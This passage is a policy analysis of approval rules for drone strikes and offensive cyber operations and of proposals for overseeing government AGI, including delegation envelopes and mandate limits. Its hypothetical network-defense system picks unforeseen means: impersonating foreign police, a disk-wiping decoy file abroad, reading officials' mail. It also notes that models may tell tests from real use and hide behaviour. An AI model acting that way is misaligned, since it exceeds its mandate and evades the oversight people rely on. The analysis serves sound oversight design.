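In February 2025, at a meeting with commanders of US Africa Command, Hegseth signed a directive that eased these limits. CBS News reported that commanders had gained more freedom to choose targets, but it was unclear whether commands elsewhere had received the same directive. Senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Military leaders had complained that the previous administration's involvement made them too slow to hit targets before they were gone.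 One senior defense official told CBS News that the new approach might weaken terrorist groups faster, but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

The released rules don't include total strikes or civilian deaths, so they can't show whether either rose or fell after each change. In 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear how many military actions had taken place under the new policy, and the White House and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Outside groups estimate the totals from press reports and military statements, but even a perfect count would be hard to interpret.

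The effect of the rules on the number of strikes is hard to isolate because the wars changed at the same time. The 2017 rules cite the spread of ISIS and al-Qaeda networks as grounds for giving agencies more freedom. If strikes rose after 2017, the looser rules might have caused the rise, or a growing enemy might have caused both. The way strikes are classified can also change. Africa Command distinguishes deliberate strikes, which went through high-level review under Biden, from defensive strikes to protect American or partner forces in imminent danger, which the command can usually authorize itself. A tighter rule for deliberate strikes gives officers a reason to describe more of them as defensive. Moving a country into the category of active hostilities would lower the number of strikes under the strict rules without reducing the number of people killed.

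Personnel changes complicate the comparison further. Shortly before the 2025 directive became public, the administration dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argued that over the following year he weakened the posts meant to keep American forces within the laws of war. Any rise in civilian deaths after 2025 could come from the loss of White House approval, the loss of lawyers willing to object, or both.

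### Offensive cyber operations

The cyber rules cover breaking into computers in other countries, which is similar to what the AGI system in the running example might do to defend government networks. President Obama's 2012 directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, required "specific Presidential approval" for any operation that the agency head judged reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy and serious economic effects. Except in emergencies, the president also had to approve operations likely to cause effects inside the United States.

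C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, later described the old process more broadly, as requiring the president's approval for offensive and defensive operations outside American networks. The difference may have been small in practice, because a cautious agency head can foresee harm to foreign policy in almost any intrusion abroad and risks little by referring the decision to the president. The directive also required agencies to coordinate with one another and, with some exceptions, to get the consent of the country where the effects would occur.

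The intruders copying the tax agency's files at ten past three in the morning have rented servers in a neutral country. Under the 2012 directive, the government would normally need that country's consent to break into those servers, unless it invoked self-defense or the president granted an exception. The defense secretary could order an emergency action without waiting for the president, but only to prevent imminent loss of life or damage with a lasting national impact, and only if significant consequences were unlikely. A theft of tax files might not meet that test. If it did, the secretary would have to tell the president as soon as feasible.

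In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a classified one, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The Pentagon's top lawyer said the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. PJ Media's *White House Authorizes "Offensive Operations" As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), a blog post quoting the Washington Post, gives a rough threshold, under which the military could skip the lengthy approval process for actions that fell short of a use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic impact.

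If that account is right, the most serious operations probably still needed the president's decision. The main change would have been for lesser operations, which previously had to pass review by other agencies even when they did not strictly require the president's signature. CyberScoop reported that critics of the old process blamed it for needless delay, while defenders valued it as a way to think through all the possible repercussions of an attack.

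John Bolton, then the national security adviser, said the memorandum had "fundamentally changed" how the government decides on offensive operations, according to The Washington Times (2019). A senior defense official told reporters in April 2019 that he could count the operations from eight to ten years under the old process "on less than two fingers", and that there had been "many more" since the previous August.

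Taken literally, "fewer than two" means one operation or none, so two operations in eight months would exceed the previous decade's total. The officials declined to give the new number. The speaker was also anonymous and was defending a policy his department liked. Still, at most one operation in about a decade is striking, even if exaggerated, because officials had built an expensive capability and almost never used it.

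Other things changed along with the approval rule. That year's defense bill classified clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activity, so the covert-action statute no longer applied to them. Cyber Command had more experienced people by then, and Congress had authorized action against certain states that carried out malicious cyber activity. Lawfare, a site on national security law, also attributed the faster tempo to the combination of these changes. One general told reporters that his forces had previously been confined to the Pentagon's own networks. During the 2018 midterm elections they worked abroad with the State Department and European Command, and he said the mission left an ally more secure.

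A higher tempo also doesn't show that the operations were good ones. Some observers feared that delegation would lead to escalation, though Borghard, in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, thought this fear might be overblown. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had pressed to see the memorandum, said after reading it that he was more confident the necessary checks were in place. But he also wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations, which alone cannot show whether any attacker gave up.

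The dispute resumed in 2022. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, urged the president to keep the memorandum unchanged and objected to efforts within the administration to pull back the delegation and add oversight, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. He cited speed and the need to deter Russia.

The government has since taken the opposite approach with private companies. In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted American firms to hack foreign criminal organizations on the government's behalf. Each package of operations needs written approval from two program directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). Detailed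 procedures were due by October 11, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026). It is too early to judge the results.

The design is a useful precedent for an AGI operation run through a contractor, because it requires consent for each operation when someone outside the government's chain of command does the work. But the two signatures are not fully independent, because the president can dismiss both department heads.

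### What asking each time changed

The cyber case is the best evidence that requiring approval for each operation reduces the number of operations. It is much harder to establish whether the operations it prevented should have gone ahead. The government is not known to have published a list of the strikes or intrusions that reviewers rejected, and a rejected strike might have killed a bomb maker or a family mistaken for the target. Review can also improve a proposal without rejecting it, for example when another agency points out that the target is a source of intelligence, and a count of operations would not show that.

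The drawbacks of the stricter rules are only slightly better documented. The complaints about delay come mostly from the officers the rules held back, though they may still be accurate. Some rules allowed for urgent cases. The 2013 procedures let an agency bring a fleeting opportunity to the president with a shortened review, and the 2012 cyber directive gave the defense secretary emergency powers. Nobody is known to have counted the targets that escaped while officials deliberated. These processes also handled proposals from people, which arrive slowly enough for a committee to read, whereas an AGI system might send far more.

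The two kinds of approval also differed in how easily a president could undo them. Congress wrote the broad mandate of 2001 into law, and ending it takes another act of Congress. The limits on strikes and cyber operations were presidential policy. Presidents rewrote the strike rules three times between 2013 and 2025 without a vote in Congress, while the 2001 law stayed in force. Under both the 2013 and 2017 rules, the president could also authorize action outside them. If a government authorized an AGI system by statute but restricted it by presidential memorandum, a later president could likewise remove the restrictions without Congress and leave the authorization in place.

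Approving each target separately did leave a better record inside the government. Under the 2013 procedures, officials had a profile of each named person, legal conclusions and the views of other departments before a strike, and a report within two days after it. The 2017 rules required the report when an operation or campaign ended or was renewed, so a long campaign could run for months before the agency had to give a full account.

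Outsiders saw far less under either method. Under the 2013 procedures, certain members of Congress were to receive notice of each new plan and each operation, and updates on named targets at least every three months. Congress also passed a law requiring the Department of Defense to explain how it chose its targets, which led to the department's *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations*. The administration released a censored version of the procedures to the public only in August 2016, when a lawsuit was about to force it to do so.

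Even Congress had to wait for the 2018 cyber memorandum. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties requested it in writing. After months without an answer, lawmakers used the annual defense bill to demand it and to require a yearly written summary of all named military cyber operations. Langevin counted more than 17 months before the administration provided the documents.

Reports under the 2001 war authorization were the vaguest. Savell found that the executive branch had told Congress about "support" for counterterrorism in Niger without acknowledging that American troops might fight there. It cited the authorization only after militants ambushed and killed four American soldiers during an attempted raid in 2017 and the incident became public. In 2025 Congress was still using its control of funding to get information it had not been given. That December's defense bill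 withholds funds until the defense secretary hands over unedited videos of every strike in Latin America and copies of the classified orders to carry out operations, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights*.

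## What do proposals for government AGI require to be approved?

Most published proposals would require someone to approve an AI system before the government trains or uses it, but few would require anyone to approve the instructions officials then give it. No government is known to have adopted any of the researchers' proposals described here, so the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons and several bills in Congress are useful comparisons.

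### One deployment at a time

O'Keefe proposes that Congress list "Protected Use Cases" and ban agencies from using AI in them unless a statute explicitly allows it. These are government functions in which an AI system could seriously threaten the constitutional order and courts could do little to repair the damage afterward. His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. The Posse Comitatus Act has the same structure, barring the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly permits it. Many agencies would fall entirely outside O'Keefe's ban.

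A president who wanted to use AI in a listed function would send Congress a detailed request. The request would describe the AI models and their technical safeguards, include test results, and specify who may operate the system, its permitted and prohibited uses, how overseers could check on it, and which changes the agency could make later without asking again. After bargaining over the terms, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting that one deployment, and the ban would still cover every other system. The bill could add reporting duties or an end date, and could make the approval void if the agency violated any required safeguard.

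Congress would be consenting to a plan. For example, it might approve a system that recommends tax fraud cases for prosecution, and officials could then run it on any number of taxpayers. Even that much detail isn't guaranteed. O'Keefe concedes that Congress cannot bind itself on how specific later approvals must be, because each approval is a new law. In a crisis, members could pass one sentence allowing the Justice Department to use AI in investigations, which would be about as open-ended as "run this agency".

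Congress would approve in advance certain classes of AI that seem unlikely to endanger liberty, so work in those classes would need no separate request. O'Keefe suggests narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, because it probably wouldn't displace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. He acknowledges that narrow systems also carry serious risks. Face recognition, for example, could help a government track its opponents without replacing any officials.

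Congress would also approve testing and development in advance, since an agency can't describe a system it hasn't had a chance to build. A generous budget for prototypes would attract companies that might otherwise worry about a rejection at the end. An agency could abuse this exemption by calling real investigations tests, so the statute would have to define testing carefully, which O'Keefe thinks drafters can do.

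The list of permitted changes may be harder to write. Congress could let agencies maintain the system, improve its interface and strengthen its security, but forbid them to adapt it to riskier uses. Congress could also approve a small deployment first and allow a larger one as it gained confidence. O'Keefe does not specify whether an agency could replace the underlying model with its successor. If so, the approval would cover a system that no member of Congress had examined. Otherwise, the agency might need a new statute several times a year to keep up with what private companies use.

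Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. But federal prosecutors work for the president, so an official who broke the ban because the president ordered it would mainly risk penalties under the next administration. A pardon could remove the risk of criminal penalties.

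O'Keefe argues that Congress can judge one finished system more easily than it can write rules for all government AI, because building a safe system involves a huge number of design choices that Congress can't settle in advance. He compares the process to a confirmation hearing, where senators weigh a nominee's character without a legal definition of good character. The comparison is imperfect because a nominee has usually spent years making real decisions, while a new AI system has mostly test results. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to tell a test from real use, and might hide what they would do outside the test.

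Congress would need its own experts to interpret such results, and O'Keefe does not want it to depend on testing bodies in the executive branch. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with a permanent technical staff, made up of majority and minority teams and some shared nonpartisan employees. The majority party would get more money, with protections for the minority. The office would run some tests itself and check the quality of tests by agencies and outside groups. It would also let members try out prototypes, and its cleared staff would handle classified requests.

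O'Keefe accepts that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that giving it more technical decisions could weaken the government's ability to act. He mainly replies that the alternative is worse, because he cannot see how automating the executive branch could go well without closer oversight from Congress. He adds that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in major weapons purchases. The comparison with rations is imperfect, because they were easier to understand than a model's test results.

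The ban would also reverse the effect of gridlock. At present, a deadlocked Congress mostly leaves the president free to deploy AI, but under the ban, deadlock would keep the system switched off. Gridlock would still make it hard to enact the ban, because the bill would need the signature of a president who would probably oppose it. It would also make it hard to withdraw an approval early, because that would take another law, which the president could veto.

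### Approving the model

Hastings-Woodhouse would require consent earlier, while engineers are still building the system. In her design for a project directly controlled by the government, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to forbid the project's most dangerous steps. One model for choosing its members is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five people to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Her board would be considerably stronger than the nuclear board, which can only recommend changes.

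Engineers would need separate approval from the board before training a model, refining it, letting anyone in the project use it, or giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, they would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. For comparison, American nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

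Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't think anyone can yet make a full case of this kind for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but resuming it would require a new safety case and a supermajority of the board.

The board would rule, as far as possible, only on technical safety. It would decide whether the network-defense system could safely connect to the internet, but not whether the government should use that connection to break into servers abroad. Hastings-Woodhouse draws this line partly to keep a few experts from gaining too much power, which is reasonable because they weren't elected to make foreign policy. She admits that the line is blurry. For example, the board could check whether a forecasting system makes up its predictions, but whether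 it is wise to act on them also depends on how rivals would respond. Her paper does not cover the danger that such a project would concentrate power. Even if the board did its job perfectly, a president could end up with a safe, capable system and few limits on its use.

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that a group of governments make the main decisions. The plan borrows from Intelsat, an organization that countries set up to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, with votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

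Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Members would also vote on limits to the document that shapes the AI's behavior. One suggested limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

The main text adds that two-thirds of the founding members must agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent of the shares, and another 10 percent would be reserved for countries that follow the rules. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies among them would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and the vote count excluded their shares, the United States' 52 percent would be just over two-thirds of the remaining 77 percent.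 It could then make even major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

Forethought's plan lists deploying a model as a major decision, but not choosing its tasks afterward. Unless the members settled those tasks as a condition of deployment, choosing them would take only a simple majority, so Washington would decide. The plan also includes a promise that members will not use AI to violate the sovereignty of outside countries that refrain from training frontier models. The neutral country in the running example could appeal to this promise, but it would have no vote on the break-in.

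### Orders that need more than one person

Davidson and colleagues come closest to requiring consent during execution. They propose that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to apply this rule. The army could keep its ordinary chain of command and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates, any of whom might refuse. Alternatively, a large force could act as a single unit, but only on orders that several senior people had approved. Larger changes in strategic aims could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

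Using the chain of command would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But it would slow down weapons whose speed is a large part of their value, and a general can often replace officers who object. Approval from a few senior officials would be quicker, but less independent if they all owed their jobs to the same president. The court would be the most independent, but its veto is weaker than a consent requirement because the order goes ahead if the judges stay silent or hear about it too late.

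Both methods apply to orders, so they work roughly at the level of an operation, but an order can be as broad as a plan. Five officers could approve the order "Secure the border" and still leave the weapons to choose every target. If the number of approvals depends on the size of the change, someone also has to decide which changes are large, and the person giving the order will want to call the change routine.

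For civilian government, Davidson and colleagues propose limiting the purposes advanced AI can be used for, without requiring approval for each order. Officials could use it only for legitimate state functions, not to consolidate their own power, and several parties would oversee its use. Where possible, developers would train a system to follow only orders that fit its institution's official purpose. A benefits system should then refuse to write a minister's campaign speeches, but it would probably still carry out most of the six actions in the housing-benefits example.

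Some of the group's other suggestions would require consent for particular pieces of work. An AI system might refuse research that could help someone hide a secret loyalty in a new model unless several people signed off, and experiments that used a lot of computing power could need more signatures. In a centralized AI project, the legislature might have to approve top appointments and even some high-stakes decisions. For offensive hacking, Davidson and colleagues ask for several people to monitor, log and review what the AI does, which is not the same as approving it beforehand. They are unsure which rules would work best, and warn that overcautious rules would reduce productivity and so be easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

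They also want government contracts to let AI companies veto especially dangerous deployments. American policy seems to be going the other way. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy.

### What the Pentagon already reviews

The Defense Department has required senior approval for some autonomous weapons since 2012, under Directive 3000.09. A pending U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Under the directive's 2023 version, senior officials review such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to DOD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program.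 ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) notes that some weapons are exempt from the review.

The officials approve a weapon rather than its individual targets, so one favorable review can cover every later attack as long as commanders follow the laws of war and their other orders. The directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment is still undefined. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't require the operator to get permission before an attack. The strictness of the reviews is also hard to judge because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about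 which weapons went through them.

The directive may soon change. The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it and to review key guidance every year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego said the update was due within 90 days and quoted its aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

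### The bills in Congress

Several lawmakers want to put the review into law so that the Pentagon can't rewrite it on its own. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, supported this in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), but thought a statute alone might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control eroded.

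The Senate Armed Services Committee included the review in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it finished in June. The draft would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene, and shut them down, and would require the systems to record how they selected targets, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An operator who can stop an attack has less control than one who must approve it, particularly when the attack takes seconds. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

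The draft would also forbid a few uses of AI, regardless of who approved them. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The military could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The draft also directs the department to deploy agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

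A review of weapons could miss an AGI system that plans a war but never fires anything. The House version begins to address this by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But the Pentagon would write those guidelines for itself. The committee's bill also included a framework to speed up the authorization and deployment of AI models on the department's platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4682, would apply its requirements both to weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates.

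The final text of the FY 2027 defense policy bill was still unsettled in the fall. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on July 22, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add robust limits.

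Another Senate bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, covers the companies that supply the models. Vincent (2026) described its terms in October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Contractors with AI deals worth at least $100 million would tell the Pentagon about their security, who has access to their model weights, and any troubling behavior by their models, including unprompted actions. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material weakness or worrying conduct in a model. These rules would help the Pentagon judge its suppliers but would not require anyone to approve what the Pentagon does with the models.

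### What is left to the person giving instructions

Several of these arrangements do not fit the four levels neatly because they require approval of the AI system, not of the work the government gives it.

| Proposal or rule | What needs approval | Who approves it | Closest level | What remains open afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | One specified deployment in a listed function | Congress, by statute | Plan | Any instruction within the approved uses |
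| Hastings-Woodhouse | Training, internal use and wider permissions | An expert board, by supermajority | Mostly before the work begins | How the government uses the system strategically |
| Forethought | The developer, limits on the model, and deployment | Member countries, by two-thirds | Goal, in part | Everyday use, which the United States could decide alone |
| Davidson and colleagues | Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons | Several officials, with a possible court veto | Operation | How the weapons carry out the order |
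| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon, before development and fielding | Senior defense officials | Mostly before the work begins | When commanders use it, and against whom |
| Senate defense bill | The same review, now required by law | Senior defense officials | Mostly before the work begins | Any use that the bill does not ban |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Nothing; contractors report to the Pentagon | Nobody | None | Every use |

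Focusing approval on the system makes sense because a badly built one is dangerous no matter who instructs it, and a legislature can examine one deployment far more thoroughly than thousands of orders. But this approach protects the public much better from engineers' mistakes than from a leader who wants to misuse the system.

Suppose all these arrangements had been in force when the intruders began copying the tax agency's files. Congress would have approved the network-defense system only if it had put foreign hacking on O'Keefe's list, and his suggested entries are mostly domestic. The board would have allowed the system to connect to the internet. Under Davidson and colleagues' rules for offensive hacking, several people would have monitored and reviewed the break-in. If a contractor's model had acted without instructions, the company might have had a week to tell the Pentagon. None of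 these arrangements would clearly have required anyone outside the executive branch to approve the attack on the neutral country's servers beforehand.

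## How can a mandate's scope limit a system that chooses its own means?

If nobody outside the executive branch has to approve the break-in abroad, the mandate's wording is the main thing keeping the network-defense system out of the neutral country's servers. So far the mandate is one line, "Defend the government's computer networks." Drafters can add limits, but the system will look for means they never considered, so the limits have to apply to actions that nobody has described.

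### Seven kinds of limit

Drafters can restrict the system's purpose, means, targets, territory, and resources, the size of its effects, and its power to delegate work. Each restriction leaves a gap if used alone.

| Limit | Example | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to keep intruders out of government networks | Reading every official's mail, since any of them might be helping the intruders |
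| Means | Only by blocking network traffic | Blocking all traffic to the tax agency on the day returns are due |
| Targets | Only machines that the intruders control | Wiping a hospital server that the intruders have taken over |
| Territory | Only inside the country | Searching every home computer in the country for the intruders' software |
| Resources | Only with a fixed budget and a fixed amount of computing power | One cheap command that erases a ministry's only copy of its records |
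| Size of effect | No more than 200 computers disabled at once | Copying the files on all of them, which disables none |
| Power to delegate | No handing work to contractors or other AI systems | Anything the system does by itself |

A limit on purpose is the easiest to write and probably the weakest, because an inventive system can connect almost anything to its purpose. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives the example of a security agent told to "contain suspicious hosts" (computers on a network). If the agent recognizes suspicious computers by a few telltale signs, intruders can avoid those signs. They can also plant false information in the incident notes the agent reads. The agent would then act against the wrong computers while still pursuing its assigned purpose.

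A limit on effects works better when the system uses unforeseen means, because it applies however the system causes the effect. But the drafters have to choose what to count, and they have to count it across all copies of the system. Otherwise, fifty copies could each disable 200 computers, for a total of 10,000. For similar reasons, Dykstra wants every chain of delegation to lead back to a human, with a record of what each link authorized and under what conditions.

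Several limits together rule out much more than any one of them does. Searching home computers satisfies the limit on territory but violates the limit on targets. The 2001 war authorization, by contrast, limited who could be attacked but not the territory, the duration or the size of the force.

### Listing what is allowed, or what is forbidden

A mandate can list the means the system may use, or it can permit any means it doesn't forbid. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording takes the second approach, with existing law as the list of prohibitions.

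The difference matters most when the drafters forget something. If they leave a useful method off a list of permitted means, the system has to stop and ask, which alerts officials to the omission but may give the intruders time to get away. If they leave a harmful method off a list of prohibitions, the system may use it, and officials may learn of the omission only from the damage.

Suppose the system drafts an email to the company that rents out the foreign servers, posing as the local police and ordering the company to unplug them. Few people writing a mandate would think to prohibit impersonating a foreign police officer, so a list of prohibitions would probably let the email through. A list of permitted means would stop it even if no one had anticipated it.

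A list of permitted means can still be loose if its verbs are broad. Permission to "manage staff," for example, would have allowed the housing-benefits system to move the lawyers to the call center. For work that can do little harm, such as sorting log files, a government may need only a short list of prohibitions.

### The delegation envelope

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, April 2026) gives a formal version of a bounded mandate, called a "delegation envelope", which is the set of actions that an institution has approved in advance. The system may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must either refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing outside it. The paper is about AI agents in ordinary organizations and presents no experiments. Both authors are executives at a company that develops two of the systems they mention.

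An action has to meet four conditions:

- **Semantic:** the action belongs to the task, correctly understood.
- **Evidentiary:** it rests on evidence that the rules accept, such as current records from an approved source.
- **Procedural:** it uses a permitted method, with any required tests and a way to undo it.
- **Institutional:** the system has the authority to take it without further approval.

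In one example, an AI agent rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. It may hold a seat on its own if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost stays under a cap. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old, and a person must approve any international change.

In the simplest version, each condition is either met or not. But an agent often can't be certain, so Armesto and Kolb add a version with probabilities:

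D = { a ∈ A : Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ] ≥ α(R(a)) }

The envelope contains every available action whose probability of meeting all four conditions is at least the threshold for actions of that severity.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The delegation envelope |
| a ∈ A | An action a, from the set A of all actions available to the system |
| σ, ε, π, ι | The semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions |
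| ∧ | "And" |
| Pr | Probability, given everything after the vertical bar |
| h | The history of the task so far |
| K | The written terms on task, evidence, method and authority |
| R(a) | A score for how severe the action is |
| α | The required probability, which can rise with severity but never fall |

Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. the system finds signs of the intruders' software on a clerk's laptop and on the server that pays tax refunds. It could cut off either machine. For each cutoff, it estimates (with numbers invented for this example) a 99 percent chance that the action belongs to its task, 95 percent that the evidence is sound, 98 percent that the method is allowed and 97 percent that it has the authority. If the four estimates are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 89 percent.

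The government has scored the severity of actions from 0 to 10. It requires a combined probability of at least 85 percent for scores up to 3, and 97 percent for scores from 4 to 7. Cutting off the laptop scores 2, so the system may go ahead. Cutting off the refund server would stop payments to thousands of people and scores 6, so the system has to wake an official. Whether or not the estimates are independent, the combined probability must lie between 89 and 95 percent, which is enough for the laptop but not for the server.

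The formula does not specify who estimates the probabilities and scores the severity. If the system does both, an overconfident system expands the range of actions it may take. Dykstra answers that people must set the boundaries beforehand, and that the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it."

A threshold for single actions can also be too lenient for a system that takes thousands of them. At 89 percent, roughly one laptop cutoff in nine would break at least one condition, so a thousand cutoffs would include more than a hundred improper ones. Armesto and Kolb partly address this with an extra condition on whole sequences of actions, which can cover their order and cumulative risk. In their example, a company lets the same employee draft and approve payments, but forbids anyone from doing both for the same payment. The network-defense system would need such a condition too,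 because a series of cutoffs that each looked harmless could stop a whole ministry from working.

Finally, a better model or a new tool can enlarge the envelope even when the terms don't change, because it adds to the actions available to the system. Armesto and Kolb show that stricter conditions can only shrink an envelope, but their proof assumes that the available actions stay the same.

### Rewriting the one-line mandate

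The flight example has a written field for each condition, and a government could write the network mandate in the same form. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Field | Bounded mandate |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep intruders from entering the listed agencies' networks, copying their data or damaging their machines. No other purpose, including investigating officials. |
| Permitted means | Install approved updates, block network traffic, cut off infected machines, reset stolen passwords, and place decoy files to detect intruders. |
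| Means that need fresh approval | Entering, altering or disabling a machine the government doesn't own; deleting data; reading private messages; cutting off any system that pays the public or runs emergency services. |
| Targets | Machines on the listed agencies' inventories. |
| Territory | The system acts only on machines inside the country. |
| Evidence | Before a cutoff, two separate monitoring tools must show an intrusion within the past 15 minutes. |
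| Resources | Existing equipment and a fixed amount of computing power. No purchases. |
| Size of effect | At most 200 machines cut off at any time and 500 in a week. None for more than four hours unless an official agrees. |
| Power to delegate | The system may run copies of itself, which share these limits. It may not give work to contractors or other AI systems. |
| Duration | Until June 30. |
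| Anything else | Not permitted. The system must ask the duty official, and do nothing if nobody answers. |

The four-hour limit follows Dykstra's suggestion that a cyber-defense agent be allowed to contain a threat temporarily on its own but need an operator's confirmation before making lasting policy changes. Dykstra also recommends that an agent's authority shrink as its evidence weakens. For example, if one of the two monitoring tools failed, the system could still block traffic but would need approval before disconnecting a machine.

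Suppose the intruders have taken over forty office printers and are using them to reach the tax files. Nobody mentioned printers when the government approved the mandate. But the printers are on the agency's inventory, both monitoring tools show the intrusion, and forty is well under the cap, so the system can disconnect the printers immediately.

The fake police email is clearly outside the mandate. Impersonation isn't on the list of permitted means, so nobody has to work out whether tricking a company into unplugging a server counts as "disabling" it.

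The third action is harder to classify. The system leaves a decoy file on the tax agency's server, labeled as a list of the country's richest taxpayers. The intruders copy it to their own server in the neutral country, where it wipes the disk when opened. Decoy files are on the permitted list, the system touched only the agency's machine, and the intruders carried the file abroad themselves. Yet the file disabled a machine that the government doesn't own, and disabling such a machine normally needs fresh approval.

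Better drafting would settle this case. The territory field could cover the place where effects occur, as President Obama's 2012 cyber directive did when it called for the consent of the affected country. But drafters can't find every unclear phrase in advance, so the mandate also needs a rule for interpreting the ones they miss.

### Major powers need clear words

One way to settle such doubts is a clear-statement rule, under which a mandate grants a major power only if it names that power. Destroying data in another country is a major power, and "place decoy files" doesn't name it, so the system would have to ask first. The system could place a decoy that only recorded when someone opened it on the agency's own server without asking, because the same words ordinarily cover that.

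American courts recently interpreted a broad grant of power to the president. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat "regulate . . . importation" of foreign property, among other things. In 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used those words to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. He also changed the rates at will, raising one rate on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent.

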